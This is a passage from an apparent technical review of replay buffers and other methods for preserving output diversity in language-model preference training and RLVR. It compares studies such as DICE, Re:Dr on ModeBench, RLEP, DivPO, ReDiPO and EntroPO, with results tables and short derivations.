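Qin and colleagues tested whether a larger pool helps only because it offers more candidates. They compared two ways of enlarging the pool on GSM8K, both with diversity selection. With replay, the model generated 10 new solutions per question in each round and the old ones stayed in the pool, which grew from 10 to 60. Without replay, the latest model generated the whole pool in each round, from 10 solutions per question in the first round to 60 in the last.

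The pools were therefore the same size in every round, but replay required 60 solutions per question in total, compared with 210 without it. Replay also kept the outputs more varied on every measure the team compared. Extra sampling helped in later rounds but did not match replay.

This experiment provides the strongest evidence for replay in repeated preference training, because the number of candidates and the selection method stayed the same. It supports the view that later policies rarely generate some of the solutions earlier policies generated. But it is only one experiment, with one model on school mathematics. The loss also included likelihood training, so the benefit may be smaller with DPO alone.

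The paper says that each round trained on "all the preference pairs constructed so far", but it is unclear whether this includes pairs from earlier rounds. If it does, even the plain version used some replay, and the experiments compare different ways of choosing old answers rather than comparing replay with no replay.

### Replaying the original preference data

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied replay with ordinary chat requests and a plain DPO loss. Its method, DICE, starts with a DPO-trained model and uses that model to score its own answers. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO training to its probability before, minus a length penalty. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and DICE pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

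A model that judges its own outputs can reinforce its own errors, so the team mixed in pairs from the original DPO training dataset. This dataset is kept permanently, and its labels don't depend on the current policy. The team tested different replay shares while keeping the total at 9,600 pairs per round, so each replayed pair replaced a fresh one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

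| Share of original pairs | Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 39.1 |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

For Zephyr, a 50% replay share gave the best scores, but 25% was worse than no replay. This irregular pattern suggests that noise accounts for some of the differences, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0% and 50% on Arena-Hard overlap substantially. For Llama-3, a 10% share made almost no difference and larger shares lowered the scores. The team suggests that a better model writes better answers and so needs less replay.

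Most of the improvement came from the fresh pairs. Before DICE, Zephyr scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3 scored 18.2. Training without replay therefore accounts for 6.2 points of Zephyr's 8.0-point gain and 8.7 points of Llama-3's 9.4-point gain.

Replay may have helped Zephyr mainly by letting it improve for a second round. After one round, its AlpacaEval 2 score was 18.9 without replay and 19.0 with a 50% replay share. The run with replay reached 20.7 in the second round. The table still gives 18.9 for the run without replay, so it seems to list the better score from the two rounds, which would mean that this run did not improve after the first.

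But replay did not keep the improvement going. In a third round of DICE, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 20.7 to 14.0 for Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 for Llama-3. The team suspects that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop.

Training on only the original pairs was much riskier for Zephyr. Its score rose to 13.4 after one further round, then dropped to 5.0 after another. Updating the reference between the rounds made little difference, with the score dropping to 4.6. Llama-3 continued to improve slightly under the same treatment. Training too often on trusted pairs can therefore still harm the policy.

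DICE isolates the effect of replay on win rates more clearly than any of the developers' accounts. Its experiments show that a model can still get good chat scores when a modest share of its training pairs are old. They do not show whether replay prevents narrowing or forgetting, because they did not measure variety or test the model for lost skills.

### Self-play and changing preferences

Self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, reuses the model's old answers as examples of what to avoid. In each pair, the chosen answer is human-written and the rejected one comes from the model. After the first round, each training set combines new model answers with those from the round before, so it has 100,000 pairs instead of 50,000.

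This reuse can't restore a solution mode that the policy has lost, because the model's old answers appear only as rejected ones. It may keep the policy from returning to earlier mistakes, but it also increases the risk of squeezing. The human-written answers are a permanent set of good examples, but they are meant to teach the model rather than preserve what it used to write. The published comparisons vary the amount of data and the number of passes through it, but they don't test the reuse separately.

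Other methods address preferences that change from one domain to the next. Qi, Li and colleagues proposed fast-slow online DPO in 2024. It trains two small sets of added weights at different speeds, and the version for changing domains combines the weights learned in each domain. Continual PPO, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback to a sequence of tasks. It weights each sampled answer by whether it should mainly teach the policy something new or preserve its previous behaviour. Both methods aim to reduce forgetting, but neither isolates the effect of replaying old examples, so we can't tell from their results whether a replay buffer would help.

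*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on 2,048 high-reward answers, each the best of 32 samples. To combine this with methods for reducing forgetting, the team collected the best answers from several rounds and fine-tuned the starting model on them. Restarting prevents weight changes from accumulating over the rounds, while the data still includes answers from later policies. Because the procedure changes both the starting point and the data, it does not provide an estimate of the effect of replay.

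### Two systems from 2026

Rho and colleagues compared their robot-training method with a DPO baseline to which they added replay. The baseline used Diffusion-DPO, a version of the DPO loss for models that generate outputs by gradually removing noise. One rolling buffer held 40 preferred attempts and another held 50 rejected ones, and the trainer paired them at random. Each round produced 50 new attempts, and at most the top 40%, or 20 attempts, entered the preferred buffer, so that buffer covered at least two rounds.

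Randomly pairing attempts from different rounds can produce wrong labels when the policy is improving. Suppose users want the robot to move an object as far as it can. A preferred attempt from two rounds ago might have moved it 6 cm, while a rejected attempt from the latest round moved it 8 cm. If the trainer pairs them, DPO will train the policy to prefer the shorter movement. It is safer to keep each original pair intact or compare the attempts again before pairing them.

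The team introduced the buffers together with a limit on how much suppressing rejected attempts could reduce the loss, limits on the size of updates, and averaging of the model's weights. They report that the changes made training much more stable, but did not test the buffers separately or measure how varied the resulting behaviour was.

A separate experiment with their own method shows why a loss of variety could matter in later rounds. They trained two starting policies on demonstrations with the same average lifting height but different spreads, then steered both towards higher lifts. The more varied policy reached about 24 cm with a success rate above 85%, while the less varied one reached only about 20 cm and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

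In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) applied replay to a 7-billion-parameter language model that rewrites proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They trained separate models to shorten proofs, divide them into more independent parts, or reduce the number of results they cite by name. The loss combined DPO with likelihood training on the better proof.

Their buffer controls the proportion of training problems whose proofs the model has already improved in an earlier round. If there are too many, the system removes the easiest. If there are too few, it brings some back in place of other problems. Depending on the setting, it then adds the old proofs to the new ones, replaces the new ones with the old, or uses only the new ones. When it uses only new proofs, the system replays problems but not answers, so it can't directly restore a proof style that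 the model has stopped producing.

Ahuja and colleagues tuned the replay proportion separately for each round and each goal. Moderate replay tended to work well for shortening proofs, but the best settings varied. Their main results do not compare the method with a version without replay, and they did not measure how varied the proofs were.

They credit the buffer with preventing collapse and allowing "monotonic improvement over many rounds", but their results show improvement for only two or three rounds. The table gives the average improvement when the model chooses the best of 16 attempts at each proof.

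| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More independent parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer named results | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | not reported |

The team attributes the later declines to saturation, meaning that the model had already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite proofs. That is plausible, but narrowing could also cause the declines if the model kept trying familiar rewrites and stopped finding others. Counting the distinct kinds of successful rewrite in each round would help tell the two explanations apart.

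## Storing one example of each kind of answer

A buffer that stores every success fills up with the policy's most common answers. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a partly trained policy fills its buffer with thousands of near-identical moments, such as a gripper hovering over an object in almost the same position. Random samples from such a buffer mostly repeat what the policy already does.

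Suppose a policy always answers a prompt correctly, using method A 90% of the time and method B 10%, and the buffer holds its answers in those proportions. In the softmax model, likelihood training pushes each method's score by its share of the replayed examples minus its current probability. For B that is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so replay leaves the 90/10 split unchanged. If the buffer instead holds one answer per method, replayed equally often, the push on B is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If B later falls to 1%, 90/10 replay pushes its score up by 0.09, and equal replay by 0.49.

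d'Aliberti and colleagues built their method on equal replay. The experiments on it all use RLVR, not preference training, because the method needs a way to recognise when two answers belong to the same solution mode.

### A checker that also identifies the mode

The ModeBench benchmark contains puzzles from five domains. For each answer, its checker returns either a failure or the answer's solution mode.

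| Domain | Task | Two correct answers are different modes if they have | Known modes per test problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | complete a colouring in which no connected points match | different colourings | 6.3 |
| Countdown | combine given numbers to reach a target | different calculations | 4.5 |
| Python factors | write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | different lists of divisors | 229 |
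| MathIR | choose steps from a menu to solve an equation | different intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | different sets of ingredients | 18 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. The answers 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are different modes, while 6 + 3 + 9 is the same mode as the first. The policy never receives a list of the modes. ModeBench has five difficulty levels. The averages in the table are for the easiest level, which most of the training experiments used. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per domain.

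### Narrowing in small models and in leading ones

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three RLVR methods: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Dr. GRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. MaxRL divides by the group's average reward instead, which gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are scarce. Pairwise correct-mode diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and domain. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

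A 0.5-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 99% of its diversity under GRPO and Dr. GRPO across the domains where diversity was measurable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not restore the lost modes.

The team also tested seven leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They converted diversity into an effective number of modes, 1 / (1 − diversity), which is 2 for an even split between two modes and 1.22 for a 90/10 split. (Yu and colleagues use an entropy-based version.) The seven models averaged between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring, compared with about 19% for an even spread. On the Python problems at that level, the model's 512 attempts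 per problem covered an average of 1.3 modes out of about 355.

These results don't show that RLVR narrowed the leading models, because the team had no earlier versions to compare them with. The prompt also contributed to the narrow range of answers. When the team removed hints about how to solve the MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more mode in every eight correct answers.

### One stored answer per mode

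In the replay method, each training prompt has its own buffer, which starts empty. When the policy writes a correct answer in a new mode, the system stores that answer. Later answers in the same mode don't change the buffer. A buffer holds at most 16 answers, one per mode, and never drops any, whereas the buffer in *DyJR* drops answers after eight steps. Once a buffer is full, the system doesn't store or replay answers in new modes.

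At each update, the policy generates 16 answers to one prompt and trains on them with Dr. GRPO or MaxRL. The system also trains on everything in the next non-empty buffer in a fixed rotation, using the likelihood loss with equal weight for each mode. This loss is separate from the RLVR loss, so the stored answers don't affect the advantages of the fresh ones. Its weight is about a tenth of what a correct answer contributes under Dr. GRPO when the other 15 are wrong.

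Adding replay to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr, and adding it to MaxRL gives Re:Max. Replay needed no extra sampling and lengthened the smallest model's runs by about 1%. The control runs used the same code and the same number of fresh answers, with the replay gradient set to zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that if a buffer stops changing and its replay weight stays constant and positive, there is a minimum above zero that no stored mode's probability ever falls below. The proof covers a single prompt and gives each mode its own adjustable score. It assumes that training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps, without clipping, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

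Under these assumptions, training steadily lowers a single quantity, λ · L − F(P). Here L is the average of −log p over the stored modes, λ is the replay weight, P is the probability of a correct answer, and F is a function that rises with P. Since P can't exceed 1, F(P) has a maximum, so L can rise only by a limited amount. But L would grow without limit if any stored mode's probability approached zero. This gives

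p ≥ exp( −k · ( L₀ + κ/λ ) )

for every stored mode, where k is the number of stored modes, L₀ is the value of L when the buffer stopped changing, and κ is the maximum strength of the RLVR update.

With the settings of the Re:Dr experiments, κ/λ is 160, so the guaranteed minimum for two stored modes is below 10⁻¹³⁸. No realistic number of samples would include a mode that rare. A stronger reason to expect replay to work is that its push on a stored mode, λ(1/k − p), approaches λ/k rather than zero as the mode disappears.

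In the same model, replay lowers the probability of every answer outside the buffer, in proportion to that answer's current probability. This includes correct kinds of answer that the policy has not yet produced, or that it first produced after the buffer was full.

### Gains in accuracy and variety

The table shows how much replay added to each RLVR method, averaged over the domains. Pass@8 is in percentage points, and diversity is pairwise correct-mode diversity.

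| Model | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: diversity | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3, 1 billion | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

For the smallest model, the team reports that Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% over plain Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes. Re:Max adds replay and also changes the RLVR method from Dr. GRPO to MaxRL. The change to MaxRL accounts for about 5 of the 36 percentage points gained in pass@8, and replay for the other 31.

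Some of the gain in accuracy reflects how badly training went without replay. In the smallest model's Python runs, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, so almost all groups gave the policy nothing to learn from. Generating 50% more fresh answers did not help, but tuning the control's settings did in four of the five domains. In graph colouring, for example, tuning raised pass@8 from 32.5% to 42.9%, though diversity was 0.05, still far below Re:Dr's. In the six comparisons where the control had a reasonable amount to learn from, replay still added about 25 points to pass@8 and 0.14 to diversity.

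The team trained its largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, only once per method in each of four domains. Average pass@8 was 44.7% with MaxRL and 78.7% with Re:Max. More than half of this difference came from MathIR, where the run without replay ended with no correct answers. Replay increased diversity in Countdown and graph colouring but slightly reduced it in PantryPlan, from 0.38 to 0.35.

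Storing different kinds of answer can help if the task changes. Researchers sampled four correct answers to a graph-colouring problem from each policy, then made one colour choice unavailable. At least one of the four answers was still valid about 20 percentage points more often with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO. In MathIR, where both policies had almost no variety, the difference was 0.1 points.

### Equal weights, a single stored answer and RLEP

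To test equal weighting directly, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the smallest model with the same kind of buffer but weighted each mode by how often it appeared in fresh correct answers. Equal weights gave 0.32 more distinct modes per eight answers, not counting the first correct one (95% interval 0.27 to 0.36). Pass@8 differed by one percentage point, with an interval of about 13 points either way. The test supports equal weights for variety but, because the Pass@8 interval is so wide, shows little about their effect on accuracy.

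Storing only the first mode found for each prompt achieved 58% of Re:Dr's gain in diversity, so much of the method's benefit comes from storing any successful answer at all. The softmax model doesn't predict this gain, since replaying a single mode should eventually concentrate the policy on it. The gain possibly occurs because all prompts share the same weights, so rehearsing different kinds of solution on different prompts keeps several of them available.

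Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, replayed correct answers without sorting them by kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once, had it write 64 answers to each question and stored the correct ones. They then restarted training from the original model, adding two randomly chosen stored answers to each group of 16 fresh ones. The best accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 38.2% to 39.9%, and the new run matched the first run's best score after 135 steps instead of 380. This comparison doesn't include the compute used for the first run, and the team did not measure how varied the answers were.

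If 90% of the stored answers use one method, two answers drawn at random will both use it 81% of the time. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests of RLEP on the smallest model, the stored answers were even more uniform, averaging 1.00 to 1.02 modes per prompt. The team therefore also tried a version that filled its store with the policy's own successes during training. The table gives pairwise correct-mode diversity at the end of training.

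| Domain | Dr. GRPO | RLEP, store filled during training | Re:Dr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Countdown | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Python factors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| MathIR | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PantryPlan | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The better store gave RLEP about 35% of Re:Dr's average gain. Unequal weighting may explain only part of the remaining gap, because RLEP's replay also weakens as the policy answers a prompt correctly more often. RLEP puts stored and fresh answers in the same group, so the stored answers' advantages shrink when most of the group is correct. Re:Dr keeps the replay weight constant.

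### Replay compared with a KL penalty

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with a fixed reference as an alternative to replay. They trained the smallest model with Dr. GRPO and six penalty strengths, with β from 0.001 to 0.3.

The KL penalty did better than Re:Dr in PantryPlan and Python. In PantryPlan, β = 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for Re:Dr. The starting model already had a diversity of 0.91, so staying close to it kept the outputs diverse. In MathIR, the same penalty gave slightly more diversity than Re:Dr (0.10 against 0.04), but its pass@8 was 20.7%, compared with 81.6%. In graph colouring, no penalty strength matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

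A fixed reference therefore works well if the starting model is varied and already fairly accurate. Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can remove much of a model's variety, so many models are not varied enough even before preference training begins. Replay can keep kinds of answer that are rare in the starting model, provided the policy samples them at least once.

### Searching for modes that sampling misses

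*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a small simulation of RLVR that tracked modes after they had become too rare to appear once per group on average. Only 2.6% of them recovered within 200 updates. A buffer filled during training therefore has to store examples of such modes before they become rare.

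In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) filled the buffer before training and deliberately searched for rare modes. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote database queries in SQL, and a program compared each query's result with the correct one. A second language model listed possible approaches to each question. The team then asked the untrained model to use approaches missing from the buffer, and kept at most one correct query for each combination of approach and structure. Eight rounds raised the number of filled slots from 1,132 to 2,708. During GRPO training, the model replayed a fixed selection of 1,500 stored queries.

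| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with replay of the searched store | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the searched store, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

The two replay runs stored the same number of queries and used the same amount of sampling to find them, so the difference of 1.7 strategies measures the benefit of a more varied store. It doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the rule of one query per slot. Replaying ordinary samples still did far better than GRPO alone, which produced 3.0 strategies. The last row shows that replay must continue throughout training. The team counted strategies from the structure of the queries, not the second model's labels, so errors in those labels can't have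 inflated the counts.

### When the program's definition of a mode doesn't fit

The results also depend on which solutions the ModeBench checker counts as different. It treats 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 + 3 as different modes because they add different numbers first. In Python, it counts 2 and 9, which multiply to 18, as different answers when the task is to return a divisor of 18. When d'Aliberti and colleagues treated such paired divisors as the same, Re:Dr's advantage on the second level fell from 0.43 to 0.08 distinct modes per eight answers, but with a more neutral prompt it was still 0.56.

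Ordinary mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so all correct solutions to a problem count as a single mode and each buffer holds one example. Replay still helped Dr. GRPO on these benchmarks. On AMC23, pass@32 was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after Re:Dr. But MaxRL without replay also reached 85.0%, and adding replay made no difference. On programming problems written by people, replay increased the share of correct answers during training by only 1.4 percentage points.

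### Recognising modes in essays and advice

For an essay or a piece of advice, checking whether a new answer repeats a stored one would require another model. Embedding distance is the simplest option. Li, Galhotra and Cardie used it in their mathematics experiments, storing up to three correct solutions per problem that were far apart in meaning. They replayed a solution only if it had become less likely than under the starting model. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.2% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 37.9% with GRPO and 37.6% when they replayed the same solutions constantly. Constant replay preserved slightly more variety but seems to have limited learning. They still had a program to check that each stored solution was correct.

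A classifier trained on human judgements could be closer to what users care about. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended requests, trained one to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would still gain from seeing the other, as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The classifier learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, and one member of the team was responsible for the labelling. It could read only 512 tokens, too few for most essays. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same human labels to train a version that reads 8,192 tokens. Research on creative writing still relies on such tools, and *Creative Priming* (2026) uses both classifiers and embeddings.

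People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a different answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider two answers meaningfully distinct when a model recommends the same brand of wallet for different reasons, but a shopper who only wanted a brand name might disagree. *RISE-RL* (2026) instructs a language model that judges creative writing to compare features such as perspective, tone and imagery, and not to require different plots. A buffer that followed this rule could fill up with versions of the same story.

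If a classifier wrongly labels 5% of repeated answers as new, a common mode that appears 100 times during training would almost certainly get a second place in the buffer, assuming the errors are independent. With two real modes, the common one would then receive two thirds of the replay instead of half, permanently, because the buffer never drops anything. Mistaking a new mode for an old one does less harm if the error is random, since the policy may sample that mode again. But a classifier that relies mainly on topic might always treat two opposing pieces of advice as the same, and then the rarer one would never enter the buffer.

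A language model judge could apply a more detailed definition, but it would need more compute. Comparing 16 new answers with 16 stored ones takes up to 256 judgements per prompt. With either tool, the policy would earn no reward for making a repeated answer look new, because replay doesn't use the mode to calculate the reward.

Equal weighting is also harder to justify without a checker. In ModeBench, every stored answer is correct, so rehearsing them equally does little harm. With a preference judge, poor advice may enter the buffer, and the policy would then rehearse it as often as the best advice. Developers could admit only answers above a certain score and rescore them each round, but the judge's biases would then determine which kinds of answer the buffer keeps.

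## Other ways to keep outputs varied

Replay can bring back answers that the policy has almost stopped producing. Other remedies are meant to keep those answers from disappearing by changing which preference pairs are used in training, what the loss rewards, or how much the policy can change. Some also use replay.

### Choosing pairs for variety

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only how they select pairs. Under their rule, DivPO, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The chosen answer is the most unusual one in the top ρ percent of the score range, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary one in the bottom ρ percent. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another language model judges it the most different. Setting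 ρ to 0 gives the usual best-versus-worst selection, and setting it to 50 makes every answer a candidate.

DivPO addresses two causes of narrowing. It can choose good answers with slightly lower scores, and among good answers it favours rare ones, which are otherwise at a disadvantage because they are sampled less often. But it can't choose an answer that the policy didn't sample, so it needs many samples per prompt. In one experiment the team drew 100 answers per prompt, and an answer with probability 0.02 is still missing from 13% of groups that size. Most of the compute goes to generating and scoring these samples.

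The largest gains were on a single-prompt task in which Llama-3.1-8B had to invent a person's first name, birthplace and occupation. The table shows the share of distinct values among the valid outputs from 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes.

| Pair selection | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (valid against invalid output) | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, favouring rare words | 45.0% | 54.1% |
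| DivPO, favouring low probability | 45.7% | 46.3% |

The share of distinct values was more than six times as high, at 54.1% compared with 8.5%. This is a difference of 45.6 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 45.6% improvement. A separate reward model scored all these versions similarly for quality.

The experiment also allows a direct comparison of variety under offline and online DPO, which the entropy curves from the semi-online experiments did not. Online DPO produced fewer than half as many distinct values as offline DPO, although the training reward depended only on the output's format. The sampling loop would cause this kind of narrowing. However, the result comes from one prompt, and the team picked each run's checkpoint by its reward, so the checkpoints may come after different numbers of updates.

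The gains were smaller for longer text. When the task was to list five keywords for a story title, DivPO with ρ at 30 produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model expanded the keywords into full stories, the advantage was only 15%. That 15% is a difference in wording, and the difference in content may be smaller.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, found that their own implementation of DivPO did not increase variety. They compared it with their method, ReDiPO, on NoveltyBench by counting how many different answers each model gave to a prompt.

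| Model | Pretrained only | Fully trained | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

On Llama, DivPO prevented most of the loss of variety that ordinary DPO caused, so it may be better at protecting existing variety than at restoring variety that earlier training removed.

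ReDiPO uses the pretrained model as a source of the missing answers. The pretrained and fully trained models each write 16 answers to a prompt, and the fully trained model rewrites the pretrained model's answers in its own style. ReDiPO then filters the answers for safety and quality, pairs those with similar reward scores, and marks as chosen the answer in each pair that is less similar to its closest neighbour. This closed 55% to 72% of the diversity gap between the fully trained and pretrained models.

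ReDiPO in effect replays an early policy, and it deals with staleness by rewriting old answers as text that the current model is likely to produce. It is more elaborate than DivPO, using a safety judge, a reward model and an embedding model as well as the two generators. The rewriting kept at least part of the original topic in 70% to 93% of the cases people checked. Accuracy on checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4% for Llama but changed little for the other two models. All results come from single runs of offline training, so they don't show whether the recovered variety would last through further rounds of training.

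### Favouring answers that the reference finds unlikely

Another option is to change the target that DPO aims for. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, added a reward for entropy, with weight λ, to the usual KL penalty, with weight γ. The optimal policy of their method, EntroPO, is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( γ/(γ+λ) ) · exp( r(y) / (γ+λ) )

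The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which brings the probabilities of equally rewarded answers closer together. With the team's settings, γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, odds of 9 to 1 between two such answers become 7.4 to 1. Ordinary DPO's target would keep them at 9 to 1. EntroPO therefore reduces the unevenness a model inherits from its reference, including any that earlier sampling caused.

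The formula also has a consequence for repeated training that the paper does not derive. If the reference moves every round and training solves each round exactly, the odds between the two equally good answers fall to 2.3 to 1 after ten rounds. Reward differences also stop accumulating, because the policy approaches exp(r/λ) instead of concentrating without limit. But at λ = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 still leads to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Raising λ to 0.1 would reduce these odds to 2.7 to 1, but it could spread probability over bad answers. An answer whose reward is lower by 1 would have about 1/22,000 of a good answer's probability, and a language model can write far more than 22,000 bad answers for each good one, so the bad answers could be more likely in total. A fixed reference would limit this risk by keeping nonsense unlikely.

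Yu and colleagues tested EntroPO on models that fix software bugs by using tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 43.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% after EntroPO. With 16 attempts and a system to select the best, it reached 57.7%. EntroPO's advantage over a multi-step version of DPO grew with the number of attempts, as one would expect if its attempts were more varied. Attempts at the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the DPO version. That measurement included failed attempts, so it doesn't show how varied the correct solutions were.

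EntroPO adds little overhead, since it needs no additional model or samples. But performance falls if λ is too large relative to γ. The team trained only offline. They suggest the entropy term could matter more in repeated rounds, but leave this to future work.

### Controlling entropy during training

Petrenko and colleagues act on the updates directly, in RLVR. Their rule for how an update changes entropy implies that reinforcing likely tokens concentrates the policy. One of their methods, REPO, offsets this by changing each token's advantage:

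adjusted advantage = A(a) − b · L(a)

L(a) is again the token's log-probability minus the average at that position, and b sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and b is 0.1. The correction lowers the common token's advantage by 0.02 and raises the rare token's by 0.20. In the tested version, an automatic controller doubles b when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. A second method, ADAPO, instead adjusts the clipping rule to allow larger increases in a token's probability when entropy is too low, and neither method needs extra samples.

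Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the same methods without entropy control. But the best result on AppWorld came from RLOO, which has no explicit entropy control. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO, using fresh samples for every update and a more precise number format, completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the hard ones. Entropy control is therefore most useful in systems that need to reuse samples for speed.

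It is less suitable for restoring answers the policy has nearly lost. In the example, the expected push on the rare token is its probability times its extra advantage, or 0.02. If the token's probability falls to 0.1%, the push falls to 0.0007, whereas the push from likelihood replay would approach its full strength. The controller's target is also questionable, because a policy that makes fewer mistakes should end below its starting entropy. Holding entropy constant may therefore add randomness without preserving any solution modes. In *DyJR*, entropy bonuses alone barely changed accuracy.

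### Penalties that cover the reference's answers

The usual KL penalty averages over the current policy's own answers. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference policy's answers instead:

forward KL = average over y from π_ref of [ log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

Only the second term depends on the policy, so minimising this penalty is the same as maximum-likelihood training on answers sampled from the reference. The penalty becomes large if the policy gives any of those answers a probability near zero.

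In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this penalty in RLVR. Before training, they sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model. For prompts that the model usually solved, they stored a correct answer and applied the penalty. The other prompts had no penalty, so the policy could explore. The method amounts to a permanent replay buffer, as the paper notes. It needs one round of sampling in advance but no reference model during training.

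The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on database queries from the Bird benchmark. Spider is a second query benchmark, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
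| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, pass@16 was almost the same with forward KL as with the usual penalty. Forward KL's clear advantage was on tasks outside the training data, so these results are stronger evidence about forgetting than about narrowing. In a separate test with five styles of query, the model trained with the usual penalty mostly wrote in one style, while the model trained with forward KL kept more of the styles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the two also applied to different prompts.

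A small store provided much of the benefit. With only the 692 prompts that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, about 8% of the training set, Jensen–Shannon training reached 73.5% in pass@16 on Bird. Using every prompt raised this to 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but accuracy on one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

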